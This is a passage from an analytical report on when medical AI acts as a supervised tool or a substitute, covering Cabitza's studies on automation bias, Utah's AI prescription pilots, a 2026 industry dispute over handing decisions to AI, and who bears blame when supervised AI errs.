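Neither experiment included a knowledge artifact, so the paper's own proposal remained untested. The paper describes two real projects at a large IT company that failed because they did not fit people's work. In one, a sales team had a simple formula for predicting which clients would leave. The developers replaced it with a machine-learning model whose precision was over 90%, but the sellers eventually stopped using the model because they could not see why a client was on the list or what to do about it. The old formula also gave a verdict, but the sellers could check it against the data.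 This suggests that the main problem was that nobody could check the model's verdict, and adding an explanation would be an obvious remedy.

### The white-box paradox

Cabitza doubts that explanations are a safe remedy. An explanation is supposed to make a "black box", a model whose workings people cannot follow, transparent. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) point out that an explanation is another output of the system and can also be wrong. A wrong explanation that is clear and reassuring can mislead people who might have doubted the answer alone. They call this the white-box paradox.

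To study it, they had 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena read 20 ECGs with a simulated AI that was right in 70% of cases. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant. The readers rated the wrong explanations slightly lower than the correct ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers who rated the explanations highly also tended to finish the experiment with more trust in AI.

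In a clearer example from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), twelve radiologists judged 240 MRI scans of knees with the help of an AI that was 80% accurate. In one arrangement, they gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The less expert radiologists were right 84% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the regions that had influenced it, they were right only 73% of the time, below the 77% they managed without any AI. The more expert radiologists dropped from 85% to 80%.

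The less expert group had only four radiologists, and the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. In the same study, highlighting made little difference when the AI gave its diagnosis first, and ECG readers did slightly better with written explanations than without. But among people who gave their own view first, explanations significantly increased automation bias in both the knee and the ECG tests. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. Explanations seem able to increase or reduce overreliance, depending on the task and on how people receive them.

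This complicates the case for the knowledge artifact, because one of its eight functions is to highlight the informative areas of an image. Cabitza's own results suggest that this function should come with a test of whether it helps.

### Deliberate friction

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) argue in *Never tell me the odds* that some decisions should stay a little difficult so that people keep thinking. They call tools built on this principle "frictional AI". These tools are meant to help with a decision while limiting over-reliance and loss of skill, whereas software designers normally try to make everything as easy as possible.

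Their experiment came closer to testing a knowledge artifact than anything in the 2021 paper. Sixteen orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. Each first recorded a diagnosis. The system then showed three similar past cases, two that matched the doctor's answer and one with the opposite answer, without giving a diagnosis of its own. The doctor could then reconsider.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. They changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. The residents found the tool more useful than the specialists did, although 60% of the specialists improved and none of the residents did.

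In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tried a version that resembles a courtroom. The system highlighted the parts of an image that supported each of two opposing diagnoses and left the judgment to the doctor. Experienced users became significantly more accurate on complex cases. Less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because they had too much to take in. Natali's doctoral thesis, *Frictional AI* (2026), concludes from tests in radiology that friction can reduce inappropriate reliance without an unacceptable loss of performance.

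The benefits so far are modest and go mainly to experienced doctors. That is a drawback because, according to the 2021 paper, the less skilled are most likely to trust an AI too much.

### Who should give an opinion first?

The simplest kind of friction is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Cabitza's 2023 study compared this with showing the AI's diagnosis from the start. In the study's title, an AI that goes first is a "ram" and one that goes second is a "hound".

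ECG readers who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start were right 82–83% of the time. Those who had to answer before seeing it ended up at 63–68%, below the 70% that the AI achieved alone. Cabitza and colleagues had not expected this, because seeing a diagnosis first might well bias a reader. One explanation they suggest is that doctors tend to defend an answer they have already given.

The size of the gap is uncertain, though. The two groups of ECG readers were different people, and we don't know how good those who saw the AI first were, because they never read the ECGs without it. In the knee study, the same radiologists worked both ways, and seeing the AI first was better only when the AI gave explanations. Without explanations, the order made no difference for the more expert radiologists, and the less expert did slightly better when they answered before seeing the AI (84% against 81%).

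Still, the arrangement closest to a plain verdict did best overall, which counts against the 2021 argument on accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues nevertheless recommend that hospitals have doctors answer first when they introduce a tool, and again at regular intervals. This shows what the doctors can do alone, whether they are losing skill, and whether the AI changes their minds for the better. In the two studies, just under half of the changes it caused were mistakes.

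### An AI that doctors never see

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, added an arrangement called displacement. A doctor reads the image without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI agrees with the doctor, the decision is final. If it disagrees, a second doctor reads the image and the majority of the three decides, so when there are only two possible answers, the second doctor's answer always decides the outcome.

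If everybody's errors are independent, the accuracy of displacement is

*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*,

where *H* is the accuracy of the doctors and *A* that of the AI. The first term covers cases in which the first doctor and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the second doctor agrees with that one.

Suppose the tool and each doctor would miss 10 of 100 broken wrists. The first doctor and the tool both find 81 of the fractures, both miss 1, and disagree about the other 18. The second doctor looks at only those 18 and finds about 16 of the fractures, so the hospital finds about 97 instead of 90. The result would be worse if the doctors and the tool tended to miss the same fractures.

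The researchers compared the arrangements in four medical tasks. They simulated displacement by combining answers that doctors had given separately, rather than testing it with actual pairs of doctors.

| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
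| Doctor first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement did best in three of the four tasks, but two of those three didn't test the AI-first arrangement, and on the spine X-rays the lead over doctor-first was not significant. In the two tasks that compared displacement with AI-first, it did better once and did worse once, by a wide margin. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is best everywhere and that hospitals should run a trial before choosing one.

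Displacement also fits oddly with the idea that AI should not act as an equal. The doctors never see the AI's opinion, so it can't impress or annoy them, but the AI has one of three votes and determines when a second doctor is needed. This gives it more formal power than an AI whose advice a doctor can ignore.

### Delegating too much

Besides his concern about accuracy, Cabitza warns in a Mediatrends interview, *Don't be afraid of super intelligence* (2025), that people may delegate so much to machines that they lose their skills and, more importantly, the will to pass them on. This could happen even in a hospital that kept its experienced radiologists for years, if they stopped teaching juniors to find the fractures that the tool finds anyway. If Cabitza is right, a hospital might reasonably accept a few more errors now to keep its doctors competent. How many more depends on how fast skills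 decay, which the experiments described here were too short to measure.

Cabitza doesn't object to delegation in general, and he hopes AI will take over the forms, reports and logs that fill people's working days. He also expects it to become a valuable "thinking partner" for researchers and professionals, which sounds more like a colleague than any role consistent with the 2021 paper.

### What happens to blame

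The 2021 paper says that moving decisions from individuals to a group will "re-distribute responsibility in critical tasks", but it doesn't specify who would then be responsible for what. The design could make this clearer in some ways and less clear in others.

A knowledge artifact that keeps a list of arguments would help an investigation, because the hospital could find out who had noticed a doubtful line on the bone, who had dismissed it, and whether the tool had rated the image as difficult. This is evidence about what people knew, one of the two conditions for blame.

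The design would also stop doctors from using the tool as an excuse, because it gives no verdict for them to defer to. The 2024 paper mentions defensive medicine, in which doctors defer to the machine so that nobody can accuse them of negligence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, mentions the wish to avoid responsibility as a possible cause of over-reliance.

But the maker gets an excuse instead, because a tool that gives no verdict on whether a bone is broken can't miss a fracture. The 10 misses in 100 that used to be the tool's expected errors would become the doctors' errors. Yet the maker still decides how the tool selects similar cases, and a bad selection can mislead people as much as a wrong verdict. Conflicting indications are a further risk for the doctors. After an accident, one indication will usually turn out to have pointed to the right answer,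 and ignoring it will look careless.

It is also unclear how to divide blame within the group. Kempt and Nagel (2022) argue that everyone involved in a diagnosis shares responsibility for it, as surgeons and anaesthetists do for an operation. But surgeons and anaesthetists have separate tasks, so it is often possible to tell whose part went wrong. Five doctors who discuss the same X-ray all have the same task. Each may look less carefully because four others are looking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cabitza and colleagues list social loafing and groupthink among the open problems of their proposal. A hospital could reduce the problem by having each doctor record an opinion before the discussion and naming one to make the final decision.

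Displacement raises a different difficulty. Suppose the first doctor sees a fracture, the AI doesn't, and the second doctor also misses it. The first doctor is outvoted two to one, and the patient goes home without a cast. The first doctor was right and, in the version that Cabitza and colleagues simulated, never learns that the AI's reading was different. The second doctor made an ordinary mistake without hearing from the first. Neither doctor could have stopped the wrong report once the votes were in, but the hospital could have prevented it by choosing a rule that lets them talk to each other before the patient leaves.

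## Where a tool ends and a substitute begins

Displacement is hard to classify because the AI casts one of three votes, which is more than a tool normally does, but a doctor reads every image. Floridi and Cabitza both want AI to stay an instrument, so they need a way to tell an instrument from a replacement.

A *supervised instrument* is an AI system whose user keeps the decision and can check, correct or ignore what it produces. A *substitute* takes over the decision, so that no user judges the individual case. These definitions don't clearly cover a doctor who uses a fracture tool and signs every report without looking at the images. The doctor has kept the decision but judges no cases, so it isn't obvious whether the tool is a supervised instrument or a substitute.

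### Three tests

People seem to use at least three tests, which often agree:

- Last word: does a person make the final decision?
- Unaided ability: could the user have done the task without the system?
- Individual judgment: does a person consider this particular patient, flight or purchase?

For each test, "yes" means that the system is a tool.

Suppose a nurse uses a calculator to work out a dose of chemotherapy. The dose often depends on the patient's body surface area, and a common formula takes the square root of height times weight divided by 3,600. For someone who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, that gives about 1.8 square metres. Most nurses could not work out the root by hand, so the calculator counts as a substitute under the unaided-ability test. That seems wrong, because the nurse knows that the figure for adults is around 2 and would notice an answer of 18. A supervisor needs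 to be able to check results, and people can often check a result that they couldn't have produced.

An aircraft's autopilot passes the last-word test, because the crew choose the altitude and heading and can switch it off and fly by hand. But nobody considers each small movement of the control surfaces, so the autopilot fails the individual-judgment test if every movement counts as a separate case. It seems more sensible to treat a decision as a case only if an affected person might reasonably want it explained. A passenger might ask why the plane descended, but probably not why a flap moved by half a degree.

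The fracture tool always passes the last-word test, since no report takes effect without a signature. It passes the individual-judgment test only when the doctor examines the image.

The final example is a personal agent with a payment card and instructions to keep a household in groceries for up to £100 a week. The agent is a tool by the test of unaided ability, because anybody can buy groceries, but a substitute by the test of individual judgment, because it chooses and pays while the owner is asleep. The last-word test gives no clear answer, because the owner can't stop a purchase they don't know about but may be able to return the goods. One changed setting, requiring the agent to show the basket before paying, would make it a supervised instrument.

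| System | Last word | Unaided ability | Individual judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Tool | Substitute for hard sums | Tool |
| Autopilot | Tool | Tool | Depends on what counts as a case |
| X-ray tool | Tool | Tool | Depends on whether the doctor looks |
| Purchasing agent | Unclear | Tool | Substitute |

Individual judgment is the best of the three for questions of responsibility, because it picks out whether anyone had a chance to notice that something was wrong. It needs one addition, which is that the judgment has to come early enough to prevent the harm. (Unaided ability still matters for Cabitza's worry about lost skills.)

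No maker can therefore guarantee that its product is a tool. The same fracture software could be a tool in the morning and a substitute at the end of a long shift, without any change to the code.

*Behind the Paper*, an essay about an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, proposes replacing the two-way distinction with four dimensions: initiative, decision scope, oversight and responsibility attribution. These describe the grocery agent better than a single label does, because the agent has a lot of initiative but a narrow scope. But a hospital or a court eventually has to give a yes-or-no answer on whether somebody should have looked at the case.

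### Other reasons to keep AI a tool

Several other writers reach conclusions close to Floridi's and Cabitza's for different reasons. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people own robots and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or through how they let the robots learn, so treating a robot as a person would put responsibility in the wrong place. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), starts from the fact that people make computer systems. She argues that a system's behaviour matters morally because it carries the intentions of its designers and users, but that the system has no intentions of its own.

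Neither argument requires anyone to supervise the machine. A grocery agent that shops unsupervised for a year is still something people made and own. Bryson and Johnson give a good reason to hold people responsible for substitutes, but little reason to avoid building them.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle make the sociological argument that agency is a status people give to others and that it makes no sense to measure it inside a machine. They also suspect that companies could gain from persuading the public that AI models are agents, because this can move blame from developers to an opaque network. Companies may be similarly tempted by the word "tool", because a maker who calls its fracture software "only a tool" is moving blame towards the doctor.

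Ben Shneiderman, who works on human-computer interaction, wants designers to build tools rather than teammates. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. His argument fits the autopilot well but the grocery agent less well, because people buy such an agent to avoid choosing.

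In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that people would overestimate how much machines comprehend and give them authority too early. In a later essay, *What Can We Do?* (2019), he pointed out that a machine has little to lose if its owner can copy and restore it, which makes its promises worthless. A surgeon who promises to be careful, by contrast, is risking a career. Better AI would weaken the first worry but not the second, because its owner could still copy and restore it.

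The first of legal scholar Frank Pasquale's *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. Doctors and teachers have duties to the people they serve, and part of their job is to decide what to aim for, which no performance score measures. Pasquale objects much less to automating dangerous or degrading work. Another of his laws would require AI systems to disclose who created, controls and owns them, which would help after an accident whether or not anyone had been supervising.

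*Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, also holds that AI should complement human intelligence rather than replace it. It insists that decisions about a patient's treatment stay with a person, and it expresses grave concern about weapons that kill without human control. It bases these positions on human dignity, warning that if people treat human and machine intelligence as equivalent, they may start to value one another only for the work they can do.

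These positions lead to different conclusions if AI becomes better than people at a job. Dennett's first worry would fade, and Shneiderman could welcome more automation as long as people kept control. The Vatican's position would stay the same because it doesn't depend on accuracy. But holding it would mean accepting some avoidable deaths if a machine alone would save more patients than a doctor using the machine.

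### When a supervisor costs lives or access

The case for substitutes begins with accuracy. Supporters quoted in the press point to self-driving cars: once the statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. The argument needs the AI alone to do better than a person *with* the AI, and not merely better than a person without it. In Cabitza's ECG study, doctors who had to answer before seeing the AI's diagnosis ended up less accurate than the AI alone, so this can happen. (How often it happens is a question for the wider evidence on how well people catch AI errors.)

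A different argument, from access, can work even when supervision does improve accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people need a treatment, and the available doctors have time to supervise an AI for only 400 of them. With supervision 2% of the treated patients get the wrong treatment, and without it 4% do. These numbers are invented, but the sums are instructive:

- With supervision, 8 people get the wrong treatment and 600 get none.
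- Without supervision, 40 people get the wrong treatment and everybody gets something.

Requiring a supervisor avoids 32 errors and leaves 600 people untreated. It does less harm only if an error is at least about 19 times as bad as going untreated. That could well be true of a powerful drug for a mild complaint, but it is unlikely for a blood-pressure pill that the patient has taken safely for years.

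Utah is an example of the shortage. All but five of its counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to a proposal by Doctronic, a company that wanted permission to renew prescriptions by AI. The proposal says the problems remained even after Utah allowed nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants to prescribe more. Cost also matters. A video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39, while an AI renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore.

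The access argument is weakest in assuming that people would otherwise get no treatment, since many would get it later or further from home. A service justified as "better than nothing" may also become permanent, because a state with a cheap AI service has less reason to recruit doctors for rural areas.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which a state office can waive particular state rules for one company for a limited time. The contract for the first medical pilot is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

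The AI first asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients can ask for one at any time. Under the original plan, doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, review every renewal after it was issued for the next 1,000, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first step by requiring 250 supervised prescriptions for each group of medicines. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

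The pilot continued even though the state's medical board wanted to stop it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision. Patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

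Doctronic's proposal, by contrast, claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both sides could be right, since the board was describing what a refill should involve and the company was describing what usually happens. If the company is right, patients might get more attention from the AI's questions than from a clinician who only signs the renewal. The AI would then be a substitute for a judgment that clinicians often weren't making. However, it relies heavily on what patients report about themselves, and no one examines them.

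The early results are weak evidence of how the AI performs alone, because a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated them as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about things like round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

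### The acne pilot, stage by stage

The pilot by the company Nolla Health goes further, because its AI diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. The state's own Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives a stricter first stage and less frequent reviews later:

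| Stage | As announced | As the state describes it | Status of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription | Supervised instrument |
| 2 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, every week | Substitute, with a later check |
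| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians check at least 10% every month | Substitute |

The AI becomes a substitute at the start of the second stage, when it begins making decisions that the physician learns about later. Until then, a physician must judge a case before anything reaches the pharmacy.

How much this matters depends on how fast a mistake does harm. The AI can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments from a fixed list, for adults without severe acne, and the system blocks or escalates patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. If it picks the wrong cream, a physician who notices the next day can still undo most of the damage. The same delay would be more worrying in the refill pilot, whose list includes the blood thinner apixaban. Pharmacists there offer some protection because they can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a doctor.

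In the third stage, most patients have only the AI. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). At 96%, a clinician would have chosen differently for about 40 of every 1,000 patients. A 10% sample would contain about 4 of those cases, and no physician would see the other 36. Some of the 40 would be harmless differences of opinion, and in others the AI may have been right, so the agreement rate doesn't measure the AI's accuracy.

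The state wants at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases before the second stage. A hard stop is a rule that forces the AI to hand over, for example because the patient is under 18. The condition is sensible but a weak guarantee, because after 300 cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

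### Who is liable at each stage

The formal rules barely change from one stage to the next. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires every prescription to be issued under a human physician's licence. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must either carry insurance that covers the AI's errors or self-insure. The sandbox suspends only the state's administrative enforcement.

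So the physician's name stays on the prescription while their part in it shrinks. In the first stage, the name means the physician read the case and agreed. By the third, it usually means the physician works for the company and stands behind its procedure. The state is fairly open about this for refills. According to its page, a physician approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set". Approving a protocol means judging a kind of case in advance. That makes the physician answerable for a bad rule, but it is hard to see how they could be blamed for missing something about a patient they had never heard of.

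The Doctronic agreement reflects this in one respect. The state promises not to take licensing action against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, if the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The physician could still face a lawsuit. The company accepts full responsibility for monitoring and running the system and must cover any claims against the state offices that signed the agreement.

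The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), calls it a "dangerous discrepancy" that clinicians remain subject to professional liability while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The insurance requirement partly addresses this by giving an injured patient somebody with money to claim from, but it doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame between the company and the named physician. Federal law is also uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needed federal review, and whether anyone except a human physician may issue such a prescription.

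Lawmakers who try to define the line between tool and substitute tend to use the last-word test. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from ALEC, an American group that drafts laws for state legislators, regulates "clinical AI services". It doesn't count a system as one merely because the system advises a clinician who keeps independent authority and responsibility for the decision. A doctor who signs everything unread still has that authority, so the bill would treat the AI as advice.

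A California bill comes closer to addressing individual judgment. It would require health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals retain the *ability* to exercise independent judgment, according to the summary in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A hospital that allowed twenty seconds per X-ray might well fail that standard.

### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

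In late November 2026, people in the AI industry quarrelled publicly over when to hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that people should have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

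Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society has had time to adapt. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end. He opposes the first and thinks society should remain subject to democratic processes, however efficient the alternative. He thinks the second, which includes driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, is often desirable and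 could save many lives, but he would slow or stop it in some cases, for instance if AI were building its own successors without adequate supervision. Axios, which had published the original report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

In this report's terms, Amodei accepts substitutes for tasks but rejects them for government. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "AI should be just a tool" while changing little about what they build. He has a point about the phrase. Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals* reported that a Utah senator said the Doctronic pilot reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". But the pilot was meant to let the device renew prescriptions without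 a doctor looking at each one.

Amodei's February remark also reverses the usual order of caution. Utah's office is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. Amodei would eventually hand life-critical cases over to AI because so much is at stake. The two positions can be reconciled if the right choice depends on how much is known about the AI. While nobody knows whether it is better, it makes sense to test it on a condition like acne. If it has clearly proved better, withholding it does the most harm where lives depend on it.

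The boundary between a task and government is less clear than Amodei's examples suggest. An AI that decides one claim for disability benefits is completing a task. If it decides every claim in the country, the way it weighs doubtful evidence becomes the policy, regardless of the law on disability. The important question then is whether people can still set the rules and withdraw the system. Utah's office has the formal power to end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but that power would be much harder to use if the patients had no doctors to go back to.

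## When being in control makes a supervisor blameworthy

In Utah's pilots, physicians keep their names on prescriptions that they no longer read one by one. If one of those prescriptions harmed a patient, many people would blame the physician, who was supposed to be supervising. The reasoning behind that reaction goes roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm if they contributed to it and could have foreseen and prevented it.
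2. Someone who supervises a tool continuously can foresee and prevent its errors.
3. The tool cannot deserve blame.
4. So the supervisor is to blame when the tool's errors cause harm.

Premise 1 is nearly right, but it makes too many people blameworthy. A doctor could prevent most missed fractures by ordering a CT scan for everyone with a sore wrist. Nobody would blame a doctor for not doing this, because the scans cost money, expose patients to radiation and occupy a machine that others need. So the premise should require that the person could *and should* have prevented the harm.

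"Foreseen" is also ambiguous. A doctor who knows that the tool finds 90 of every 100 fractures can foresee that it will miss some, but not that it will miss this one. That knowledge is enough to blame someone for a bad policy, such as reading images too fast. To blame someone for a particular miss, we would also want some sign in that case, such as a visible line on the bone.

Premise 2 is a factual claim whose truth depends on the case. The word "continuously" makes this easy to miss because it suggests that people who watch something also understand it and can stop it. A night guard with no keys to a building's rooms can watch them on screens for eight hours but can't go in to stop a theft.

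Premise 3 adds little to the argument. If the supervisor contributed to the harm and the first two premises are true, the conclusion follows whether or not the tool could deserve blame. Premise 3 mainly makes it tempting to conclude that only the supervisor is to blame. But premise 1 applies just as well to the other parties in the X-ray case. A hospital that set a schedule knowing it would cause misses could have foreseen and prevented the harm at least as easily as the doctor.

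Blaming the hospital does not automatically reduce the doctor's blame. If two nurses each skip a check that would have caught a wrong dose, one nurse's failure does not excuse the other's.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, work out what would have to be true of a supervisor for premise 2 to hold. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they list four conditions:

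- **Causal power:** the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power.
- **Epistemic access:** the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including that there is a risk and what would reduce it. This knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** the supervisor can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
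- **Fitting intentions:** the supervisor wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. They summarise this as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Fitting intentions are a separate, fourth condition because a supervisor with bad intentions is still responsible, even though the oversight is ineffective. In their example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions system deliberately overrides high rankings of people of colour. This person is fully responsible despite being useless as a safeguard.

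A supervisor can be responsible in this sense without being to blame, since one who prevents an accident is responsible for preventing it. Sterz and colleagues also allow for several parties to be responsible for the same risk, such as the supervisor and the organisation that uses the system.

Read literally, the definition would excuse most supervisors. Someone who meets all four conditions at the moment of danger will nearly always prevent the harm, so when an error gets through, at least one condition was probably missing. Even a doctor who was looking at a phone instead of the X-ray would be excused, because they didn't know about the fracture and so lacked epistemic access.

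We can avoid this by also applying the conditions to earlier decisions. The doctor with the phone knew that looking at the image was how to find out, could have looked, and chose not to. After an accident, we should ask which condition was missing and who let that happen.

The answer to the second question will often be the employer. Sterz and colleagues list several influences that supervisors can do little about, such as time pressure and badly designed jobs. Even a rule meant to make people careful can backfire. A doctor who has to file a report after every disagreement with the tool may stop disagreeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to having a stimulating task and some autonomy, and the employer usually decides whether a job offers either.

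### Four versions of the X-ray case

In each version, the patient's wrist is broken, the tool marks nothing, and the patient goes home without a cast. The doctor wants to do the job well in all of them, so the doctor's intentions are fitting.

| Version | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Is the doctor to blame for the miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time and an independent look | Yes | Within reach | Yes | Yes, if a competent colleague would have seen the break |
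| Seconds per image | Yes | Very little | Doubtful | Mostly not |
| A defect hidden from users | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An interface that allows only acceptance | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless there was another way to act |

A doctor with ample time studies the image, writes down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's, and can ask a colleague. The tool's failure to flag a break doesn't excuse the doctor for missing it, because the doctor had already formed a view without the tool. If a competent colleague would have found the break, the doctor is to blame. If most colleagues would have missed it too, the doctor still owes the patient an explanation but doesn't deserve criticism. To test this fairly, the hospital could mix the image in with fifty others and show them to colleagues without saying what happened, since a faint line looks obvious to people who know it is there.

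Having the doctor answer first gives the clearest grounds for blame, but Cabitza's ECG study suggests it may not be best for patients.

A harder case is a doctor who has plenty of time but has stopped looking closely because the tool has been right for months. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues say it could be a problem of self-control or of intentions that no longer fit the job. A lack of self-control can excuse someone, but a lack of commitment can't. A rough way to decide is to look at other people in the same job. The fault probably lies with the job if nearly everyone's attention drifts after a few months, and with the doctor if no one else's does.

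At twenty seconds per image, a doctor would get through 180 images an hour, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift without a break. Few people could study a bone properly at that speed or stay alert all day. The doctor still has causal power, because the report has no effect without a signature. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which make no real difference, from options that are real but unattractive. Refusing to sign is a real option, although a junior doctor might lose their job for it.

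I would put most of the blame for this miss on whoever set the schedule, if they knew or should have known what it would do.

The doctor may instead deserve blame for signing reports week after week that imply a proper examination, without telling anyone that one was impossible. A doctor who complained without result has a good defense even against that charge.

For the hidden defect, suppose that a software update crops the edge of every image before it reaches the tool and the doctor's screen, and that nothing on the screen shows this. The broken part of the bone is simply not there to see. The doctor is not to blame, having neither the knowledge nor any reason to look for it. The maker is to blame if an ordinary test of the update would have revealed the cropping. The hospital shares the blame if its own figures showed misses rising from 10 in 100 to 30 and nobody followed this up. (If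 the update crops only the tool's copy, the doctor can still see the break, and the verdict depends on how much time the doctor had.)

In the last version, the doctor notices the fracture, but the only button on the screen is "accept", and the system files the report after a minute whether or not anyone presses it. In *Don't blame me*, which reports an experiment with a simulated drone, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) agree with Sterz and colleagues that pseudo-choices like this do not make anyone morally responsible and should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. The doctor is therefore not to blame for the report. But if the doctor could phone the ward, they would have causal power through the phone and would be badly at fault for keeping quiet.

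If the software held the report until somebody pressed the button, the doctor could block the report by doing nothing, so the button would be a real option.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

A hidden defect is more troubling when no reasonable test would have found it. Then the maker has an excuse too, and perhaps everyone does, which would create a responsibility gap.

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the idea that responsibility requires control, which a manufacturer normally passes to the user through the operating manual. The user can then predict what the machine will do and becomes responsible for the results. For example, someone who burns down a house by using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one expects candles to explode.

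A machine that keeps learning after its sale breaks this arrangement, because no one can describe in a manual what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tall building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The user gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the system had changed its own settings. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even if everyone has done good work.

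This argument applies less well to a fracture tool that stays fixed between updates, because the maker can test the version the hospital will use. Matthias thinks statistics help little, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true of a single case, but a maker can still be responsible for selling a tool with a known error rate.

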